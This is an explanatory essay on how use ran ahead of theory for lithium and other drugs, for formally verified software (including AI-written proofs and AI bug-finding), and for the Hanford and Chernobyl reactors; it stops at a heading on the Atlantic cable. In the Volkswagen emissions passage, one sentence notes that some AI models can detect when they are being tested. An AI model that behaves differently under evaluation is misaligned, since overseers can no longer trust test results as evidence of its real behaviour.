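The Australian psychiatrist John Cade introduced lithium into modern psychiatry in 1949. He had noticed that urine from patients with mania was especially poisonous to guinea pigs, and he mistakenly blamed compounds of uric acid. This led him to inject the animals with lithium urate, which calmed them. Lithium carbonate, which contains no uric acid, had the same effect. He then gave lithium carbonate to patients, with dramatic results. Doctors now use lithium as the first choice for preventing new episodes of bipolar disorder, but Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, conclude that its mechanism is still not fully explained.

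Researchers have no shortage of candidates. In 1980 Loretta Hallcher and William Sherman found that lithium inhibits an enzyme that cells need to recycle inositol, a substance used in signalling. What made this finding attractive was the way lithium does it. The enzyme's speed is

v = V × S / (K + S × (1 + L/k))

where V is its top speed, S the amount of raw material, K the amount at which it normally runs at half speed, L the concentration of lithium and k a measure of how much lithium it takes to inhibit the enzyme. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* gives k as 0.8 millimoles per litre, which is also a normal level in a treated patient's blood, so L/k is about 1. In a quiet cell, where S is a tenth of K, lithium slows the enzyme by 8 per cent. In a very active one, where S is ten times K, it slows the enzyme by 48 per cent. Lithium would therefore calm overactive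 nerve cells and leave the others almost alone, as a good treatment for mania should.

Mice that lack one of two genes involved in this system behave as if they had received lithium, which supports the theory. But in 1996 two independent groups found that lithium also inhibits GSK-3, an enzyme that acts on more than a hundred other proteins. Either effect could be how lithium treats bipolar disorder. A genetic study of 40,000 people with the illness found no increased risk from common variants of the gene for one form of GSK-3. This is only weak evidence against the GSK-3 explanation, because a drug can relieve an illness by acting on something that did not cause it.

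A third theory is that lithium works by suppressing cyclic AMP, another signalling substance. *At 75 Years* objects that if this were the main mechanism, chemists should by now have made a better drug that only suppresses cyclic AMP, and they have not. The objection is reasonable but not conclusive, since a new drug can fail because it is toxic or never reaches the brain. Lithium is a single charged atom, chemically similar to sodium, and it affects so many processes that finding another effect now reveals little about how it works as a treatment.

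### How many drugs remain unexplained

Lithium and anaesthetics are unusual. Earlier reviews had found that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known target and that up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues suspected that these figures were too high. They started with 1,382 approved drugs, of which 78 were relevant and had no listed target. A computer program compared the structure of each of the 78 with molecules known to act on more than 2,500 targets, and the team then searched the literature for confirmation. Only 13 drugs, about 1 per cent of the original list, still had no sensible target. In a list of drugs approved anywhere in the world, the number without a target fell from 352 to 44, or from a quarter to about 3 per cent.

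Many of the targets listed as unknown had already been published, but the people who compiled the databases had missed them. Some of the accepted targets were wrong. Reference works attributed the effects of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, to two families of receptors. When the team tested it, the drug had no substantial effect on either family but bound to other receptors that nobody had listed.

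Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, used a stricter standard and counted a target only if it was responsible for the drug's benefit. They found such a target for 1,578 of 1,669 drugs, leaving 91 (5 per cent) without one. Dronedarone, a heart drug approved in 2009, shows why such counts differ. One database listed a single potassium channel as its target, while another listed 18 proteins and marked the role of each as unknown.

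Some newly approved drugs still have unclear mechanisms. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, or 8 per cent. For the European regulator, the figure was 12 of 424, or 3 per cent. These percentages describe drugs that reached the market, and most drugs now start from a chosen target. They do not measure how likely researchers are to explain an unexplained drug within a given number of years.

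### Imatinib, a drug designed from its mechanism

In a few cases the explanation came before the drug. In 1960 researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. Others found that the exchange joins two genes into one, which produces an overactive enzyme that keeps the cells dividing. By 1990 experimenters had caused a similar leukaemia in mice by giving them the joined gene.

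Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, then looked for a molecule that would fit into the enzyme and switch it off. They developed imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on adequate doses. Counted like the other cases, the lag from use to explanation is about minus 11 years. But the chemists did not foresee all of the drug's effects. Imatinib also acts on several other proteins, and Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues note that these account for some of its benefits and side effects.

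### How regulators managed without mechanisms

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as a syrup. The syrup killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required manufacturers to give the government evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. The law did not require them to show that the drug worked or explain how it worked.

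In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis of the lungs, which showed how to test whether a drug helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 107 patients to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. The doctors who judged the X-rays did not know which treatment each patient had received.

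A trial like this is an excellent example of black-box testing because nobody has to understand the drug or the disease. Patients differ in many ways that affect their recovery, most of them unknown. Random assignment spreads these differences across both groups, so a large gap in deaths must come from the treatment or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a gap that large. This trial also showed a limit of the method. Bacteria in many of the treated patients became resistant to streptomycin, and within five years much of the survival advantage had gone.

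Thalidomide exposed a gap in safety testing. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It damaged the limbs and organs of roughly 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961. Most American women escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law to require that manufacturers also prove effectiveness in well-controlled studies. They still did not have to explain how a drug worked, and *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* confirms that the FDA does not require this today. Biologists did not identify the main protein through which thalidomide harms the embryo until 2010.

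### What a trial with no bad results can prove

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them has liver failure. If the true risk for each patient is p, and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

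p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 patients, the upper bound on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when reports of new operations with no deaths were becoming common. A risk just under the bound is small for one patient, but if ten million people later take the drug, almost 10,000 could develop liver failure.

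The rule applies to events that would rarely happen without the drug. Harm is harder to detect in a trial when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. If 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack anyway, about 15 people would have one in the untreated group of a trial with 1,500 people in each group. A drug that raises the risk by half would cause seven or eight more, but the difference between the groups varies by about six by chance.

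Rofecoxib, a painkiller designed to block only the second form of COX, reached the US market in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial lasting up to three years found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months. Rofecoxib's designers knew its target precisely, so drugs need long trials even when their mechanism is known.

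Trials also miss harms to groups of patients they exclude. Suppose a drug injures one in 50 patients with kidney disease, and the trial excluded such patients. If they later make up a tenth of the people who take the drug, the overall risk is 1 in 500, twice the calculated upper bound. Adding more healthy volunteers to the trial would lower that bound and make the error worse. Trials can also miss harms from drug combinations, because 1,669 approved drugs form almost 1.4 million pairs, too many for any regulator to order a trial of each.

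The calculation fails when the thing being tested behaves differently because of the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Another 3,000 official tests would have produced 3,000 more passes, because p in the formula is the chance of failure under test, not on the road. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested, which a liver in a clinical trial cannot do.

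### Zittrain's intellectual debt

Zittrain, who teaches at Harvard, calls the use of answers without explanations intellectual debt. People get the benefit at once and expect to work out the theory later. They may do so quickly, after a century, as with aspirin, or never. In the essay announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he compares machine learning to a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whose answers happen to be consistently right. In the center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he is concerned less about AI's mistakes than about what happens "when A.I. gets it right".

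He gives three reasons to worry. First, without a theory, nobody can predict which unusual situations will produce wrong answers. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image software identified it as guacamole. Second, debts interact, because one system's unexplained answers become another's input, much as two drugs that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Third, if answers without theory are profitable enough, money and talent may move away from the basic research that would supply the theory.

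Zittrain largely accepts the objection that tested but unexplained treatments have saved millions of lives. He writes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. The history of anaesthesia strengthens the objection. If the authorities in 1846 had required a full explanation before allowing its use, surgeons would still be operating on conscious patients. Lithium reduces suicides, and a rule against unexplained drugs would have led to more deaths without speeding up the research.

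The reply is convincing for drugs because of conditions that Zittrain's comparison with debt leaves out. Human bodies respond to ether much as they did in 1846, so evidence about a drug accumulates for generations. Doctors can usually stop a treatment that harms a patient, and regulators can withdraw it, though thalidomide still did great damage before it was withdrawn. Zittrain wants a public record rather than a ban. The record would show where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers could start with the ones where an error would do the most harm.

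### Dates for three drugs

For a drug, the working item is the patient who takes it. A blood test can show a dangerous level of lithium before the patient feels ill, and monitors can warn an anaesthetist that a patient's oxygen is falling. There is no clear date by which doctors knew how often such checks miss a problem, so the table gives no date for detection. The table counts lithium from Cade's report, although the Danish physician Carl Lange had suggested it for recurring depression in 1886.

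| Marker | Aspirin, from 1899 | General anaesthesia, from 1846 | Lithium, from 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 1899, measurable falls in fever (0 years) | By 1899, potencies compared in experiments (at most 53 years) | 1954, Mogens Schou's clinical study (5 years) |
| Explanation | 1971, Vane's prostaglandin result (72 years) | Still incomplete (censored, more than 170 years) | Still incomplete in 2025 (censored, more than 75 years) |
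| Prediction | 1975, how long platelets stay disabled (76 years) | 1899–1901, potency from solubility in oil (53–55 years) | No accepted rule for which patients will respond by 2025 (censored, more than 75 years) |
| Detection | Undated | Undated | Undated |
| Routine use | By 1999, painkillers designed around the two forms of COX (at most 100 years) | 1986, US standards for monitoring patients (140 years) | 1970, US approval with blood tests (21 years) |

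## Software: from the first proofs to verified systems

In software the theory came early, unlike in medicine, where doctors gave patients ether and lithium for decades without an accepted theory of how either worked. Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1949, a year after the first stored-program computer ran. Programmers were slow to apply the theory, and most of the software people rely on in late 2026 still has no such proof.

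The lags here are counted from 1948, because a computer at Manchester ran the first program from memory that June. Earlier electronic computers, such as the British Colossus of 1944 and the American ENIAC of 1945, did not keep programs in memory, so operators had to rewire part of the machine by hand for each new task, as Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *Alan Turing*. Stored-program computers entered regular service slightly later, with machines such as Cambridge's EDSAC, but the difference is too small to matter.

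### Turing's check and Hoare's logic

At a conference to inaugurate the EDSAC on 24 June 1949, Turing (1949) presented *Checking a large routine*, a three-page paper on how to prove that a program does what its author intended. His example calculated the factorial of n, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only additions. In *A large routine*, Wiedijk credits him with the main concepts behind the best method of verification known today. These include the invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point, and a quantity that shrinks at every step, which guarantees that the program eventually stops.

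Few programmers could have learned the method from Turing's paper, which was printed with several transcription errors and did not appear in a corrected version until 1984. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd published a similar method in 1967, and in 1969 the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare turned it into a set of logical rules. This report therefore dates the explanation of software from 1967–69, just as it does not date the explanation of the steam engine from Carnot's book, which was neglected.

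Computer scientists now write Hoare's basic statement in the form

{P} C {Q}

This is called a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For loops, which repeat a command C as long as some condition B is true, his rule in the same notation is:

if {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}

If a pass through the loop never makes the invariant I false, then I is still true after any number of passes, and the loop condition B is false when the loop ends.

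A short program shows the rule at work. Let n be zero or a positive whole number. Set r to 0 and u to 1. While r is less than n, add 1 to r and then multiply u by r. The program should finish with u equal to n!, the factorial of n. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, gives a version of Turing's own routine that a computer can check, and its outer loop has the invariant

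u = r! and 0 ≤ r ≤ n

At the start r is 0 and u is 1, so the invariant is true because 0! is defined as 1. If it is true before a pass and r is less than n, the pass changes r to r + 1 and u to r! × (r + 1), which is (r + 1)!, so u is still the factorial of r. The new r is at most n because the old r was a whole number less than n. When the loop ends, r is not less than n, and by the invariant it is not greater than n, so r equals n and u is n!. The loop must end because n − r falls by 1 on each pass and cannot go below zero.

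Those few lines cover every possible n, whereas a tester can only try some values. But the proof treats u as a number of unlimited size. A computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can count no higher than 4,294,967,295, and 13! is 6,227,020,800, so the program gives a wrong answer for n = 13 even though the proof is valid.

### Searching every state

Writing such proofs took skill and patience. Model checking left the work to a computer. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced it in the United States in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis did so in France in 1982. A model checker starts from the initial state of a finite system, finds every state the system can reach, and checks each one against a stated rule, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. It finds any state in the model that breaks the rule and shows the engineer the exact sequence of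 steps that led to it.

Its weakness is that the number of possible states doubles with every extra bit of memory. A system with only 64 bits can have 2⁶⁴ states, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need about 585 years to check them all. Researchers later found compact ways to handle large groups of states together, but a whole operating system was still far too large to check.

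### A faulty table and a lost rocket

Two failures in the 1990s showed what ordinary testing could miss. One was in Intel's Pentium chip, which divided numbers using a lookup table with some wrong entries. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, an American mathematician, traced an error in his work on prime numbers to the chip. When the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one random division in 9 billion would go wrong. At that rate, a tester would have had to check about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Intel set aside $475 million, mostly to replace chips. Manufacturers cannot correct a chip's wiring after selling it, and they adopted formal proof for arithmetic circuits well before most programmers considered it.

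On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation software came from the slower Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. The programmers had deliberately left out a check on this conversion because the value could not get that high on an Ariane 4. On the Ariane 5 it did, and the navigation computer shut itself down. The backup computer, which ran identical software, had already failed in the same way. A valid proof that the routine was safe on the Ariane 4 could have depended on that rocket's lower speed, in which case it would not have applied to the Ariane 5.

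### How software became reliable without proof

Less than three months before that launch, Hoare (1996), a founder of program proof, gave a lecture titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Twenty years earlier, it had seemed reasonable to expect errors to limit the size of programs. Professional programmers left between one and ten errors in every thousand lines, and hardly anyone proved programs correct. Yet telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines. One researcher had reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but software errors explained only about ten of them.

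Hoare attributed software's reliability mostly to ordinary engineering. Managers made designers defend their choices to colleagues before anyone wrote code. Good testers treated a failed test as a sign of a problem in how the team worked. Programmers also over-engineered, as bridge builders do, by checking for conditions that should never arise and by making systems quick to restart. In some systems, routines that found and reset implausible records raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

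The success of debugging was harder to explain. If a program has a vast number of errors, correcting the few that are found ought to make little difference. Hoare conjectured that errors resemble two populations of mosquitoes, a vicious kind that bites immediately and a far more numerous gentle kind that hardly ever bites. People tend to use a program in the same ways, so the first users soon encounter the vicious errors. The gentle ones lie on paths through the code that are almost never executed.

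Hoare illustrated this with a system in which people detect 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it should not recur for 5,000 years. The code must then contain roughly half a million such errors (100 × 5,000). At 100 corrections a year, removing a fifth of them would take a thousand years, and Hoare thought it cheaper for everyone to leave them alone.

Theory had helped indirectly. Programmers had widely adopted structured programming, which avoids jumps from one part of the code to another, and data types, which let a computer reject some mistakes. Both had roots in research more than twenty years old. Hoare thought this delay was healthy because a company that acts on unfinished research shares the risk that the research will fail. About twenty years later, the consultant John D. Cook observed that systems had become far larger and that formal methods were still uncommon.

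Hoare's explanation is convincing for accidental failures, but it gives little reason to expect software to withstand attacks. An obscure error is harmless only while people choose their inputs for ordinary reasons. An attacker looks for inputs that reach code ordinary use doesn't, and needs only one of the half million errors.

### CompCert and seL4

Researchers began to prove substantial programs correct in the 2000s using proof assistants, in which a person writes a proof and a small, trusted program checks every step. One of the first large successes was CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a fault in it can introduce an error into a correct program. CompCert comes with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts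 the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

A group at the University of Utah tested whether the proof made a practical difference. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, which they compiled with several compilers and ran. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. The group found errors in every compiler they tried, including some in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But by early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the then-current version of CompCert produced wrong code. This is strong evidence for the value of proof, because they were looking for such errors and had found them in every other compiler they tested.

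The seL4 project verified an operating-system kernel, the part with unlimited access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved as much as possible, including device drivers, out of the kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a mathematical specification allows. They first showed that a detailed design matched the specification, and then that the C code matched the design. The kernel therefore can never crash or enter an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

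Most of the work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, such as that every reference in memory points to an object of the expected type, and had to show that no kernel operation could make any of them false. Student projects and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144, many of them simple typos that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

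### The cost per line

The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, against 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Dividing by 8,700 lines of code gives

- 200,000 / 8,700, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code
- 20 / 8.7, or about 2.3 person-years for each thousand lines of code

The true figures are slightly higher, because Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines as verified.

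The Linux kernel had about 40 million lines in 2025, roughly 4,600 times as many as seL4. At seL4's rate, a proof for Linux would need 920 million lines and 92,000 person-years. Nine of seL4's 20 person-years went into reusable tools, and Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same size to need only six. At that lower rate, Linux would still need 28,000 person-years, or 28 years of work by a thousand specialists.

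Simple multiplication may underestimate the effort of verifying a system as large as Linux. When the seL4 team changed less than 5 per cent of the code to make communication between programs faster, the change disrupted so many invariants that repairing the proof took a person-year, about 17 per cent of the original effort. On the other hand, the estimate may be too high, because much of Linux consists of drivers that have little to do with each other, and any one computer uses only a small part of it. Either way, few organisations would pay for such a proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that seL4 was still the only general-purpose kernel with a proof of this kind.

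### What a proof leaves out

Even a complete proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic could say their result shows that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to spot a mistake in it. They also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly.

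Later projects ran into the same limit. In October 2025, the makers of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly, announced computer-checked proofs for its core components. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug that was found despite these proofs and explains that they established strong properties for only certain parts of the system. A customer who hears that software is "formally verified" therefore needs to know which parts were verified and against which specification.

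### AI-written proofs

In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would soon make proof cheap enough for ordinary software. Language models' fabrications hardly matter in this work because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model or read what it wrote. An engineer at the verification company Galois had already reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps alone, though it still needed a human "project manager".

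The scale of formal verification had grown by October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem on 123 widely used open-source libraries. Google already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing dates from 1990, when researchers at the University of Wisconsin used it to crash at least a quarter of the standard Unix utilities they tried.

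A fuzz test comes with a simple specification that no input should crash the program. Researchers turned 239 such tests into theorems. Each states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try almost none of them. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and Claude could not prove some programs safe.

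OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files.

However, a library that never crashes can still be wrong, for example by decoding every picture upside down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. The theorems also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time and has no hardware faults.

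The project did try some stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs through this interpreter and the ordinary one, and the results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time. Since the interpreter was already proved to match the formal description, this comparison tested how well the description matched ordinary Python.

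At MIT, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude for a proof much closer to seL4's. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* verifies xv6, a small Unix-like system, from its compiled instructions, and covers several processors running at once and sudden power cuts. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code, ten times seL4's ratio. The work took 102 days. If both researchers worked full time, that is about 0.56 person-years, or 0.084 per thousand lines of code, a twenty-seventh of what seL4 required. At this rate, Linux would need about 3,400 person-years instead of 92,000, plus the cost of computing.

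Zeldovich is also an author of the Anthropic post, so the two results are not fully independent. Separate work supports the same conclusion. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a computer-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. That project also combined AI models with expert guidance.

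The experts' work has largely moved from proofs to specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to their agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents bad at choosing abstractions. When verifying the file system, the agents reasoned about individual blocks on the disk, and the proofs became unmanageable until the researchers made the agents reason about files and directories instead. People also had to decide what to prove. Under the main theorem, for example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer can print nothing else, apart from certain error messages. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran the system to check that it printed. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official description of the processor, which the whole proof relied on.

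Others report the same bottleneck. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, engineers found it harder to write definitions that a person could read and check than to get the proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the bugs that AI-written proofs expose but warn that a proof produced without experts does not yet settle whether the code is correct. They work for a verification company that sells such expertise, but the xv6 project supports their warning.

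Mathematics offers further evidence that proofs now take much less human effort. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* cites AI systems that have helped solve long-standing problems posed by Paul Erdős and translated prize-winning proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI might speed up interpretability as well, although there is no equivalent of a proof checker for explanations of a neural network.

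### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI models have also become good at finding security flaws directly. Models found fewer than 20 per cent of the known vulnerabilities in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The bugs that Hoare compared to gentle mosquitoes are no longer safe to ignore, because a machine can now look for them cheaply.

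Anthropic ran a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects, and people cannot keep up with the results. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports what happened next, with figures as of 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
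| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed 6 per cent of the flaws reported to them, and 0.4 per cent of the model's original list. By October the list had grown to more than 29,000 entries, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Finding a flaw does not make users safer unless someone repairs it, and they may be worse off if an attacker with a similar model finds it too.

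These figures also do not meet the test for detection. Reviewers confirmed 91 per cent of the reports they checked, which shows that the model seldom raises a false alarm but leaves out the flaws it overlooked. The benchmark comes closer to measuring how many it misses, but it consists of flaws that people had already found, and those may be easier to detect.

### Dates for theory and for deployed software

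A software fault is part of the design, so every copy of the program has it, and the same input usually produces the same wrong result. Individual errors were therefore easy to reproduce from the start. The table separates the theory of correct programs from its use on software people run. A model checker counts as detection for the theory because it finds every violation within its finite model.

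| Marker | Theory of program correctness, from 1948 | Coverage of deployed software, from 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 1948, errors that recur with the same input (0 years) | 1990, fuzzing of Unix utilities (42 years) |
| Explanation | 1967–69, Floyd's and Hoare's methods (19–21 years) | Undated, since Hoare's 1996 account is partly conjecture |
| Prediction | 1969, proofs of a small program's result for every input (21 years) | 2009 for the seL4 kernel (61 years); no method in general use by December 2026 (censored, more than 78 years) |
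| Detection | 1981–82, model checking (33–34 years) | Many flaws found by 2026, but no known rate of misses (censored, more than 78 years) |
| Routine use | By 1996, structured programming and data types (at most 48 years) | Proof still not standard practice by December 2026 (censored, more than 78 years) |

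## Cases where the science came first

Steam engines and aspirin are famous examples partly because people used them for so long before anyone could explain them, so a list of such cases makes every science look slow. The science came first for imatinib, which chemists designed from a known mechanism, and for nuclear reactors, long telegraph cables and transistors. Reactors and cables also show that people do not always use a theory once they have it.

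### How physicists diagnosed the Hanford reactor

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists explained it within weeks. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average exactly one of these splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate. Enrico Fermi calculated how large a pile of graphite and uranium a reactor would need, and his team started the first one in Chicago in December 1942.

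The first full-scale reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, made plutonium for atomic bombs. It started up late on 26 September 1944, and within hours its power began to fall. The operators withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, until all were out, but the reaction still stopped. A man on that shift later told the Nuclear Museum that he and the chief operator first looked for a water leak or a loss of helium. Early on 28 September the reactor restarted by itself, and about 12 hours later it failed again.

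John Wheeler, a physicist advising the builder, DuPont, worked out the cause from this timing. Simpson, in *Who Really Saved the B-Reactor?*, quotes his reasoning. A harmless product of fission had to be decaying over some hours into a substance that absorbed neutrons, which then decayed over some hours into another harmless one. By morning Wheeler had estimated that the two half-lives (the time in which half the nuclei decay) came to about 15 hours. That fitted the chain

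iodine-135 → xenon-135 → caesium-135

in which iodine has a half-life of 6.6 hours and xenon one of 9.1 hours, or 15.7 together. About 6 per cent of fissions produce iodine-135, and *The Xenon Trap* (2026) puts xenon-135's absorption of neutrons at nearly 3,800 times that of uranium-235.

At steady power, 0.06 xenon nuclei therefore appear for every fission. Each one either decays or captures a neutron first, so the number of neutrons lost per fission is

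0.06 × σφ / (σφ + λ)

where φ is the flow of neutrons, σ is the size of the target that a xenon nucleus presents to them, and λ is its rate of decay. At a flow of 10¹³ neutrons per square centimetre per second, xenon takes about 3.3 neutrons per hundred fissions, which can stop a reactor that has few to spare. At a flow 100,000 times weaker, it takes less than one per million. This is why, as Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up* points out, nobody could have observed the poison at earlier power levels.

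Physicists identified xenon within days because they already knew that fission leaves unstable fragments, which decay in chains with fixed half-lives. They only had to find the chain that matched. Wheeler had worried about such poisons for months. Chien-Shiung Wu had studied radioactive xenon at Berkeley with Emilio Segrè. According to her granddaughter, Segrè told Fermi to "ask Miss Wu", and she confirmed the diagnosis. Simpson finds this account plausible but concedes that no document records it.

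The remedy was to add fuel, which was possible only because of an engineer's caution. Some scientists had complained when DuPont installed many more fuel tubes than the design seemed to need, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The extra fuel made up for the neutrons lost to xenon, and the reactor held a steady power with about 1,950 of its 2,000 channels in use. Without the spare tubes, the reactor would have been too small, even though the physicists had diagnosed the problem correctly.

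### What the operators at Chernobyl did not know

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. It was an RBMK, a design in which graphite slowed the neutrons and boiling water carried away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When more of it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the power rose and made still more steam.

Engineers measure such effects against β, the small share of neutrons (under 1 per cent) that emerge some seconds after a fission instead of at once. These late neutrons make a reactor slow enough to control. If an effect adds more than β, the reaction can grow without them. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the designers had calculated that a loss of water would add 2β at first and then shut the reactor down. In calculations from 1980 and 1985, it added 5β and did not shut the reactor down.

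The control rods had another fault, which meant that an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there could speed up. Engineers observed this in 1983, in start-up tests at a Lithuanian plant and on the Chernobyl reactor itself. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said design changes would follow, but made none.

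On the night of the test, xenon had built up while the reactor ran at reduced power, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods to compensate. They knew the rules required a minimum margin of rods in the core, but thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. A computer 50 metres from the control desk calculated this margin, which took 10 to 15 minutes. In Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, the alarms for runaway power came on three seconds after an operator pressed the emergency button.

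In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators. In 1992, the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, though they still considered some of the operators' decisions very poor and could not be certain what had started the power surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its use.

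The designers knew about both faults, but nobody had calculated the effect of steam below half power, and the test took place far below that. Still, the designers knew much more than they told the operators. The operators could use the 1983 discovery only after the accident, so it should be dated from then.

### Thomson's law and the Atlantic cable

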